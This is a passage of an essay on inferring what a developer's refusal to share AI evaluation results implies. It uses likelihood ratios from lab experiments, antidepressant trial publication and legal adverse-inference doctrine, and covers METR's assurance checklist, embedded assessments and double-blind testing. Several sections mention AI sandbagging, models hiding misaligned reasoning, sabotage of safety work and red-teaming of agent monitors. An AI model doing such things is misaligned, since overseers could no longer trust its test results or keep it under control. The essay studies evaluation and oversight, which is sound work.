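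In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth tested whether more natural conditions would make receivers more sceptical. They ran a similar game at the University of Nottingham with 303 subjects, who played 30 rounds in fixed roles without feedback. Each sender faced two receivers. In one treatment, the receivers could discuss their guesses in an online chat for up to a minute. In another, the instructions described the sender as a restaurant owner who could display or withhold a food hygiene rating.

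| | Baseline | Chat | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 2 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| True average after silence | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

Neither change significantly lowered the guesses. Only 3% of the chat messages contained anything like the reasoning behind unravelling, such as the remark that a sender would surely reveal a 3, 4 or 5. Receivers whose chats contained more of these messages tended to guess lower. A committee of evaluators may therefore do no better than its members would alone unless one of them raises this reasoning.

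The Nottingham senders also made more mistakes. In the baseline they withheld more than a third of their 3s, although receivers guessed only 2.26 after silence. Like the noisy developers in the quantal response model, they made silence weaker evidence of a bad number than their incentives would suggest. If 1 and 2 count as bad, the likelihood ratios in the three treatments are about 4, 4 and 5, compared with 6 to 8 at Harvard. The two laboratories used nearly the same rules and still produced ratios that differ by up to a factor of two, so an evaluator should not claim to know a developer's ratio more precisely than that.

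People outside the laboratory do draw some inference from silence. Restaurants in England may choose whether to display their hygiene ratings, and Montero and Sheth cite a 2019 survey about missing ratings. It found that 62% of respondents associated a missing rating with poor hygiene, 17% thought the business had not had an inspection, and 9% thought it had not got round to displaying the rating. In the second explanation, the business has no result to disclose, as can happen in Dye's model. The experiment had ruled out that possibility.

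In a recent experiment on AI systems, reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 participants 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could rely on their own judgement or choose one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Some participants saw no information about the systems, others saw an accuracy score, and one group also saw the quality of each system's data. Every good system had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones.

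A high score can therefore leave considerable doubt about whether a system is good. If six of the ten systems are bad, four good systems and two bad ones have high scores, so a high score raises the probability that a system is good from 40% to 67%. If nine are bad, it raises that probability from 10% to only 25%. Participants used the scores to avoid many bad systems, and showing the scores offset a doubling of the number of bad systems.

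Participants who saw no scores used the AI systems too little when bad ones were rare and too much when bad ones were common. They learned only slightly over the 30 decisions, although they saw after each one whether the answer was right. Feedback helped more in the Harvard game, perhaps because it revealed the hidden number itself. A right answer from an AI system reveals much less about the system's quality, and an evaluator who watches a released model in use usually has only this weaker feedback.

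Erlei and colleagues decided what information to show participants, and no seller chose to hide anything, so their experiment did not measure what people infer from a refusal. Participants with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Some customers who avoid a model whose developer is silent may therefore be reacting to AI in general and not to the silence.

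### Films without reviews and dressings without labels

Film studios sometimes release a film without letting critics see it first. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that, among 1,303 widely released films, this practice was correlated with 10% to 30% more domestic box office revenue. The films withheld from critics also tended to disappoint fans, and a companion paper by the same researchers notes that they tended to be below average in quality. The higher revenue and the disappointment both fit the idea that some filmgoers do not realise what a missing review implies. But the studios chose which films to withhold, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the correlation.

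An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* covered 856 films and found that withholding a film from critics brought no extra revenue abroad or from DVDs, perhaps because reviews were available by then. Studios had withheld only 7% of the films, although withholding appeared to be profitable. The draft attributes this to studios overestimating how sophisticated filmgoers were. The Harvard senders, by contrast, had judged their receivers correctly.

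A silence this rare can still be strong evidence. Suppose that studios withhold seven films out of 100, and that six of the seven are among the worse half. They then withhold 12% of the worse films and 2% of the better ones, for a likelihood ratio of 6, even though critics see 88% of the worse films before release. (The six is an assumption, since the papers' summaries do not give the split.)

Food labels provide actual reporting rates. Alan Mathios studied salad dressing labels in 2000, and Montero and Sheth summarise his figures. Producers disclosed the fat content almost always when it was low, about 60% of the time when it was medium, and about 9% of the time when it was high. If "almost always" means 95% and the three kinds of dressing are equally common, an unlabelled dressing has a 67% chance of being high in fat, a 29% chance of being medium and a 4% chance of being low.

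High-fat dressings are about 18 times as likely as low-fat ones to have no label, but only about 2.3 times as likely as medium-fat ones. How strongly a missing label suggests high fat therefore depends on whether the alternative is low or medium fat. Similarly, a missing safety score might be strong evidence against an excellent result but weak evidence against a mediocre one.

### Antidepressant trials and the complete register

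The most useful field measurement comes from medicine. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the trials that appeared in journals.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as if favourable | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
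| Favourable | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Unfavourable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

The counts add up to 74, with 23 trials unpublished, or 31%. (*Effectiveness of antidepressants* gives 26 unpublished trials, but it also gives 31%, which fits only 23.) The likelihood ratio follows directly:

*(22 / 36) ÷ (1 / 38) = 0.611 ÷ 0.026 ≈ 23*

Just under half of the trials were unfavourable, but 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were unfavourable. In this market, a reader who assumed that an unpublished trial was unfavourable would have been right 96% of the time.

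The figure of 23 is imprecise because it depends on a single unpublished favourable trial. With two such trials the ratio would have been about 12, and with none it would have been infinite. A standard approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 160, even on the optimistic assumption that the trials are independent. The data clearly show that non-publication was evidence of an unfavourable result, but they do not distinguish well between a ratio of 10 and one of 50.

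The 11 trials in the third column were published as favourable although the FDA had judged them unfavourable, so an ordinary reader could not fully verify the published results. These trials made up 23% of the 48 that looked favourable in the journals. An evaluator who studies only missing results would overlook this error.

Turner's team could calculate all this because the FDA had the results that the journals lacked. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* explains that the agency requires companies to submit information on all their trials before it approves a drug. The FDA's reviewers also judged each trial themselves, so researchers did not have to rely on the companies to say which results were good. The register omits trials that took place after approval, and the public files lacked some figures for nine unsuccessful trials, but the register was still complete enough for researchers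 to count the trials that had not been published.

Published results alone would not have been enough to show that antidepressant trials were missing. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* used funnel plots, which graph each trial's result against its precision and often look lopsided when unfavourable trials are missing. The plots of the published trials did not look lopsided for any of the 12 drugs, although almost a third of the registered trials were missing.

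Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Companies had reported all 15 favourable trials transparently, meaning in agreement with the FDA, and seven of the 15 unfavourable ones (47%). By the same definition, they had transparently reported 11% of unfavourable trials for the older drugs. Between the two periods, medical journals and US law began to require trial registration, and the law also began to require the reporting of results.

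Failure to publish was still a bad sign for the newer drugs. All six unpublished trials were unfavourable, so the measured ratio is infinite. Adding half a trial to each count, a common correction for small samples, gives a ratio of about 13. Readers who relied on journals also still overestimated the drugs. Turner and colleagues found that the newer drugs' average benefit over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files.

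The trial list also shows how much companies can differ in publishing unfavourable results. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, which had no other unfavourable trials. All four of vortioxetine's unfavourable trials appeared in journals. A reader who applied the average to either drug would have been wrong.

### Which measurements carry over to AI developers

An evaluator of AI models can reuse Turner's method more safely than his ratio. The main obstacle is that nobody outside government has a complete register of AI evaluation results, and no government is known to have one. Summaries and late reports can't replace such a register, so outsiders cannot count the good results that stayed private, and the antidepressant ratio is so informative because it includes that count.

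Public benchmarks offer a partial substitute, because outsiders can run them on a released model, just as a laboratory can test an unlabelled salad dressing. In an invented example, a developer's launch report covers 18 of the 20 benchmarks on which its model beat the main competitor, and four of the 10 on which it lost. The developer omitted 10% of its good results and 60% of its bad ones, so the ratio is 6. This ratio would measure the developer's own habits, but it might not apply to internal tests of dangerous capabilities, where outsiders cannot check the result and the developer may have other reasons for secrecy.

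Frontier developers are also few, so a handful of decisions can dominate any average. The vilazodone trials show that unreported results can cluster. If one executive withholds ten test results for the same model, an evaluator who treats them as ten independent observations will be far too confident about the reporting rule. An industry average is a reasonable starting point for a new developer, but a developer with a track record needs its own estimate.

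The experiments matched strangers anonymously to remove the effects of reputation as far as possible, but an AI developer deals with many of the same customers, testers and regulators at every launch. The ratio could therefore be lower than in the laboratory for a developer that wants to be known for disclosing little, and higher for one that breaks an established habit of reporting.

In both the laboratory and the drug market, everyone knew which results were good, because senders always wanted a higher guess and companies wanted their drugs to look effective. With a cyberattack test, the result a developer prefers depends on whether regulators or investors matter more to it. An evaluator who does not know which matters more should not apply a ratio of 23 in either direction.

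The antidepressant figure is most relevant when the missing result would help sell the model, is easy to report, and is of a kind the developer usually publishes when it is good. It is much less relevant to an internal safety test whose results hardly any developer reports, even when they are good. For such a test, a ratio between 1 and 2 is more plausible than one near 20, unless the evaluator has specific evidence about the developer.

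### How the probability changes with the ratio

The table applies four ratios to two prior probabilities of a bad result. The tester in the original example used 20%, and 5% might suit a test that models rarely fail.

| Likelihood ratio of silence | Behaviour that could produce it | Probability of a bad result, from 5% before | Probability of a bad result, from 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer withholds good and bad results equally often | 5% | 20% |
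| 2 | It withholds all bad results and half of the good ones | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | It is about as selective as the laboratory senders | 21% | 56% |
| 20 | It is about as selective as the makers of the older antidepressants | 51% | 83% |

The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. An evaluator who starts with a 5% probability that the model failed the test and uses a ratio of 20 reaches 51%, while one who starts at 20% and uses a ratio of 5 reaches 56%. They may argue about the developer's motives when they actually disagree about how often comparable models fail. Results from other models on the same test could settle part of that disagreement.

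An evaluator who is unsure which row applies should average the probabilities of silence, not the ratios. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be selective, withholding 60% of bad results and 3% of good ones, or to withhold everything. The average probability of silence is then 80% after a bad result and 51.5% after a good one, so the ratio is only about 1.6, and silence raises a 20% prior probability of a bad result to 28%. Averaging the two ratios, 20 and 1, would give 10.5 and raise the same prior to 72%. The correct figure is much lower because a selective developer would have stayed silent only about 14% of the time, so silence raises the probability that this developer withholds everything from 50% to 87%.

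## Acting on a refusal and wording the next request

An evaluator who puts the probability of a bad result at one third still has to decide what to do about the model. The decision depends on both that probability and how bad each possible mistake would be, so two evaluators who agree on the probability can reasonably act differently.

### When to withhold approval

Let p be the probability of a bad result, L the loss from approving a model whose result is bad, and D the cost of delaying a model whose result is good. The rule is then:

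*withhold approval if p × L > (1 − p) × D*

The tester in the original example estimated p at 20% before the refusal and one third after it. Suppose L is three times D. (The numbers here and below are invented unless a source is named.) At 20%, the expected loss is 0.6D from approving and 0.8D from withholding approval, so the tester should recommend approval. At one third, the expected losses are D and 0.67D, so the tester should recommend withholding approval.

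The refusal changes the recommendation only because L is between two and four times D. If L were less than twice D, the tester should recommend approval despite the refusal. If L were more than four times D, a 20% chance of a bad result would already have been too high. The tester should then have insisted on seeing a good result before approving anything, and it would hardly matter how suspicious the refusal was.

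A weak inference can justify a strong response when the losses differ enough. Under harsh assumptions about the Chinese releases, silence had a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, which would raise a 5% probability of a bad result to 5.4%. Before the silence, the evaluator should withhold approval if L is more than 19 times D. Afterward, the threshold falls to 17.6, so the silence reverses the decision if L is 18 times D. The evaluator is still almost 95% sure that the model is fine, so it should explain that it has no result and that a mistaken approval would cause a very large loss, and should not accuse the developer of hiding a failure.

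The evaluator can often run its own test too. A perfectly reliable test would prevent both mistakes, so when L is three times D, it is worth up to 0.6D before the refusal and 0.67D after it. Testing is easier when anyone can download the model. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, lists evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 with no company involvement in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A short hold is another option. If the developer could supply the result within a week, D is the harm from one week's delay, and a much smaller p is enough to justify waiting.

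### Changing the request

The developer told the tester only that it does not share the figure. It could have sent the same reply if it had never finished the test, if the figure would have revealed the test's contents, if one department had objected, or if the model had scored very badly. The tester can word the next request so that fewer of these reasons could explain another refusal.

| Change to the request | Explanation for silence that it removes | Explanation that can remain |
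|---|---|---|
| Ask separately whether the developer ran the test, when, and on which version | The developer has no result, or no final one | It never discusses its tests |
| Ask only whether the score crossed a threshold | A full answer would reveal hazardous details, secrets or test questions | It fears liability or embarrassment |
| Agree on publication before testing | It consents only to flattering reports | It expected a bad result and declined the test |
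| Ask who can veto an answer | Somebody blocked the answer over a different score | Everybody objected to the same score |
| Offer confidential or double-blind testing | The model or the test questions might leak | It fears what the test would find |
| Announce that the evaluator publishes refusals | It thinks that nobody will notice | Answering would cost it more than the bad publicity |

A developer with no result has a good reason to admit it. In the missing-result example, where a quarter of developers had no result, readers expected a score of 1/3 from a silent developer but would expect 1/2 from one they believed had not run the test. Refusing even to say whether a test took place is therefore harder to excuse. A developer with a bad result could falsely deny having run the test, but its employees would know, and being caught in a false denial is much worse for a company than saying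 "no comment."

Asking about a threshold does more than make the request easier to answer. Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, higher results are better for the developer, and results below 0.4 are bad. Suppose also that a developer loses the equivalent of 0.3 on this scale by reporting its exact score. By the fixed-cost formula, every developer with a result below 0.6 then refuses, including all of those with bad results and a third of those with good ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and a refusal raises the probability of a bad result from 40% to 67%.

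Now suppose the evaluator asks only whether the score is at least 0.4, and that answering reduces the developer's payoff by 0.05. Scores above 0.4 average 0.7, so a developer that can truthfully say yes gets 0.65. Staying silent would get it at most 0.5, the score the evaluator would expect if nobody answered. Every developer that scored at least 0.4 therefore answers, and a refusal proves that the score is lower, provided that no other reason for silence applies. The evaluator can no longer tell a 0.41 from a 0.99, so it should set the threshold at the score that would change its decision.

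Measurement error complicates asking a developer whether its model exceeds a threshold. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian guidance written for an international network of AI evaluation institutes, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the model would exceed 80% on similar questions. The evaluator should ask about the measured score, or allow "too close to tell" as an answer.

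An evaluator can announce that it will make refusals public. This is meant to influence developers that expect readers to assume a silent company is average. It works better if the evaluator also publishes the exact request and other developers' answers, because readers otherwise can't judge how unusual the refusal was. The evaluator also has to define in advance what counts as a refusal. Otherwise, a developer can reply with a general statement about its commitment to safety and deny that it refused.

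The tester's second letter might read as follows.

> Have you run your internal cyberattack test on the version you plan to release, and if so, on what date? Did that version complete more than 60% of the tasks? If you cannot answer, please say whether a law, a contract or a company policy prevents you, when you adopted any such policy, and the job titles of the people who can block an answer. You may answer in confidence. On 1 March we will publish this letter with your answer, or with a note that you answered in confidence or did not answer.

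Letting a developer answer in confidence helps the tester, but the public still doesn't see the answer. A developer with a good answer has more reason to let the tester publish it. So unless confidentiality is routine, a note that the developer answered in confidence is mild evidence that the answer was bad.

### The assurances that METR sought from OpenAI

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it spent three weeks measuring how well the model could work alone on software tasks and reading some of the model's written reasoning. Neither kind of evidence could rule out sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or show whether OpenAI had results that contradicted METR's findings, so METR asked OpenAI a written list of questions.

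OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists three assumptions that METR considered important, with examples of what OpenAI asserted in support of them. The first was that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning. The second was that the model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research. OpenAI said the measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the computing power used in training. The third was that METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.

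An evaluator can ask for that last assurance about almost any test. METR could request it without naming internal tests it had never heard of, and OpenAI could give it without revealing a score. A developer with a contradictory result would have to admit it, lie, or leave the line blank, and a blank would be much easier to interpret than a long report's omission of a test the evaluator didn't know about.

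According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Outsiders have less information. In a LessWrong comment about METR's public report, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted, including the checklist's specific wording and further details about it. He wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. But a reader who has only a summary of an assurance cannot check whether the summary left out a qualification.

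METR repeated the exercise in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, sending the checklist one day after it first got access to the model. OpenAI answered the most critical parts five days later, and the next day it told METR which version of the model was final. A day after that, it warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. An evaluator who hadn't asked about versions could easily have published results for the wrong model.

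METR had also extended the list to ask whether the model had unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security work at OpenAI, and OpenAI asserted that it did not rely on the model for critical safety functions. The wording of another assurance had changed. For GPT-5, OpenAI had said that it knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. For the later model, it said that it had shared any such techniques with METR, which would be true whether or not any existed. Both statements are summaries, so the change may mean nothing, but an evaluator should compare successive assurances for such changes.

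METR did not independently verify the assurances and assumed for its assessment that they were true. It also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR (2026) describes similar terms for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving the conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

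METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. This is a useful minimum term for any evaluator to negotiate, because it stops the developer from suppressing the whole report. If a report included measurements of the public model but no overall conclusion about risk, readers would at least see which part was missing.

### Embedded assessments and their publication terms

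Evaluators who work inside a company can find out which results exist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that developers give independent evaluators about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved.

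An evaluator with this kind of access can read the test records and ask the people who ran the tests, which removes many innocent explanations for a refusal. What the public learns still depends on the publication terms. *Embedded Assessments* describes four levels of disclosure: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. An agreement for either kind of report could include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review.

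An exit clause can give the same public notice two different meanings. Suppose a notice states only that evaluators reviewed a company's monitoring in June. If the company and the evaluators had agreed from the start to publish nothing else, the notice would have appeared whatever the evaluators found, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If they had agreed to publish a summary, the company must have seen the findings and blocked them. Suppose companies block 90% of bad findings and 5% of good ones. The ratio is then 18, and a 20% prior probability of bad findings rises to 82%. Readers can draw the right conclusion only if the notice also states what the parties had agreed to publish.

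*Embedded Assessments* goes further, recommending detailed public reports at least every quarter and no power for the developer to block findings. The evaluator would tell readers whether each redaction matters to the report's conclusions. The developer would have to give a specific reason for denying any information the evaluator requested. The reason might be false, but the evaluator could compare it with what the developer had already shown to others.

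A developer that decides when to invite reviewers may do so when it expects them to find little. A fixed schedule or continuous review prevents this and makes a cancelled visit a refusal that everyone can see. Asking early also helps. The GPT-5 system card records METR's remark that if it had found significant risks, the best time to reduce them would already have passed.

Evaluators need to be open in their own reports as well. Under ISED's guidance, transparency is the default, and evaluators should publish at least the evaluation's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous test material, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could end up in training data. They can also share more with governments and developers than with the public.

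Everything on that list of things to withhold concerns how the test works, so a developer could not use the list to justify withholding a percentage. The guidance doesn't cover what evaluators should publish when a developer refuses to cooperate. A short list of the information they requested but did not receive would fit beside the limitations.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A developer may refuse outside testing because it does not want to hand over its model, and the evaluator may not want to hand over its questions. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tested a way around this with several outside organisations. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer never sees the test questions.

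The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The enclave first produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks it against the software it expects. The developer then uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and nothing runs until both have approved the code. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to the developer, the evaluator or both, as they decided when they submitted the code.

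The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, tested it on unused questions from a private benchmark, including some on cyberattacks and chemical and biological hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI had used only public material.

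Some trust is still necessary. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the software's fingerprint. The evaluators could not inspect all the code either, because rewriting Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, since the extra computing amounts to less than 5%.

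A developer that refuses a well-designed double-blind test cannot plausibly cite the risk of model theft, but it may still object to the legal work or to publication. The technology does not ensure publication, because the parties choose who receives the result. For example, the post and the technical report about the pilot contain no scores. This is very weak evidence about how Gemini did, since Google presented the pilot as a demonstration of the method, but it shows that an evaluator has to negotiate publication separately.

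### Whether penalties stop developers from testing

If an evaluator penalises a developer for withholding a result, the developer may prefer not to obtain it. Economists have studied this objection since the 1980s, and whether it holds depends on exactly what the evaluator penalises.

In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed a seller who can test a product before selling it. Suppose that testing is free, that buyers cannot see whether it took place, and that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had not tested, they would expect a quality of 0.5 from them. A seller could then test in secret, report any result above 0.5 and hide the rest, which would raise buyers' average estimate to 0.625. Buyers can foresee this, so they expect lower quality from silent sellers, and the usual unravelling leads every seller to test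 and report.

Suppose a law makes sellers publish every test they run. If sellers obey it, a silent seller has not tested, so buyers expect 0.5 from it and don't take its silence as a sign of a bad result. A seller that tests also gets 0.5 on average, so even a tiny cost would discourage it from testing.

An evaluator can make the same mistake without any law. If it punishes only developers that admit to having a result, developers are safest not running the test, so they can truthfully say they have no result. Asking whether a result exists helps the evaluator interpret a single refusal, but it can therefore reduce testing in the long run. To avoid this, the evaluator should treat a missing test of a major model at least as strictly as a refusal. Applying that rule to every minor version of a small model would be wasteful.

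When testing is expensive, suspicion alone may not be enough to make developers test. Suppose a test costs 0.2 and no law applies. If buyers expect every seller to test, a seller earns 0 by staying silent and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by testing, so sellers test. If buyers expect nobody to test, a seller who tested secretly would gain only 0.125, less than the test costs, so nobody tests. A regulator could move developers from the second situation to the first by announcing which tests it expects or by paying for some of them.

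Steven Shavell reached a more favourable view of disclosure duties in 1994. In his model, the cost of acquiring information varies between sellers and buyers can't observe it, so some silent sellers are ignorant. Sellers who may hide bad news acquire more information than is socially worthwhile, partly for the chance to reveal only the good news, and a duty to disclose removes that motive.

His conclusion may not hold for AI models, because the sale he studied affects a buyer and a seller, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities can protect people who are neither. A developer may therefore have too little private motive to test, and a disclosure duty that weakens this motive further could do harm. The evaluator could require the test as well as the report, or run the test itself. Even then, a developer might choose an easier test or keep its early trials so informal that they produce no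 result anyone could request.

### Adverse inference and the right to silence

Courts also have to decide what to infer when one side does not produce evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to value the stones as the finest that would fit the setting unless the goldsmith produced them. The judge had good reason to assume this, because the goldsmith had taken the stones and could have settled their value by showing them.

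Later courts have been more cautious about such adverse inferences. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the English Court of Appeal required some other evidence on the disputed point before a judge could hold a witness's absence against a party. A satisfactory reason for the absence removes the inference, and a partly satisfactory one weakens it. Since 2015, US federal courts in civil cases have had to find that a party meant to deprive the other side of lost electronic records before telling a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. An AI evaluator could similarly distinguish a test log that a developer deleted on a routine schedule from one it deleted after receiving a request.

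Criminal law is stricter still. US prosecutors may not ask a jury to infer guilt from a defendant's decision not to testify. England has allowed some inferences from silence since the 1990s, but a court there cannot convict on such an inference alone. Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein argued in 2000 that a right to silence protects innocent people even if only guilty people use it.

They argue that if juries punished silence, guilty suspects would invent stories, and juries would trust everybody's story less. A right to silence gives guilty suspects a safer choice when other evidence might expose a lie. Suppose that 60 of 100 suspects are innocent. If all 100 claim innocence, 60% of the claims are true. If 30 of the guilty suspects stay silent instead, 60 of the remaining 70 claims are true, or about 86%, so an innocent suspect is easier to believe.

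Gordon Van Kessel and Stephanos Bibas replied in the following years that real suspects do not behave like this. Most talk to the police despite their right to stay silent, and many guilty ones overestimate their ability to talk their way out of trouble. If few guilty suspects choose silence, the right does little to make innocent ones more credible. This objection is about how criminal suspects behave, so companies with good lawyers might still behave more as Seidmann and Stein assumed.

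The relative harms of the two possible mistakes also differ between criminal trials and regulation. William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the decision rule, that makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 91%. A regulator for which approving a bad model would be worse than delaying a good one can delay a model even when the probability that it is bad is below 50%. In any case, US corporations cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination.

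More importantly, a guilty suspect can tell the same story as an innocent one, while a developer with a bad score cannot credibly report a good one if the evaluator can check it. Seidmann and Stein's argument therefore gives a developer no reason to withhold a verifiable result. It applies much better to assurances that nobody can check, such as a statement that training never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning.

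Suppose approval is worth 1 to a developer and being caught in a false assurance is worth −1. If the evaluator would catch 30% of false assurances, lying is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the evaluator rejects every model with a blank on the checklist, leaving a line blank is worth 0, so a developer that cannot truthfully give the assurance will lie. If the evaluator instead responds to a blank with a month of extra testing, and the developer values that outcome at 0.5, the developer will leave the line blank because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The evaluator then knows what to investigate, and the assurances it receives are more likely to be true.
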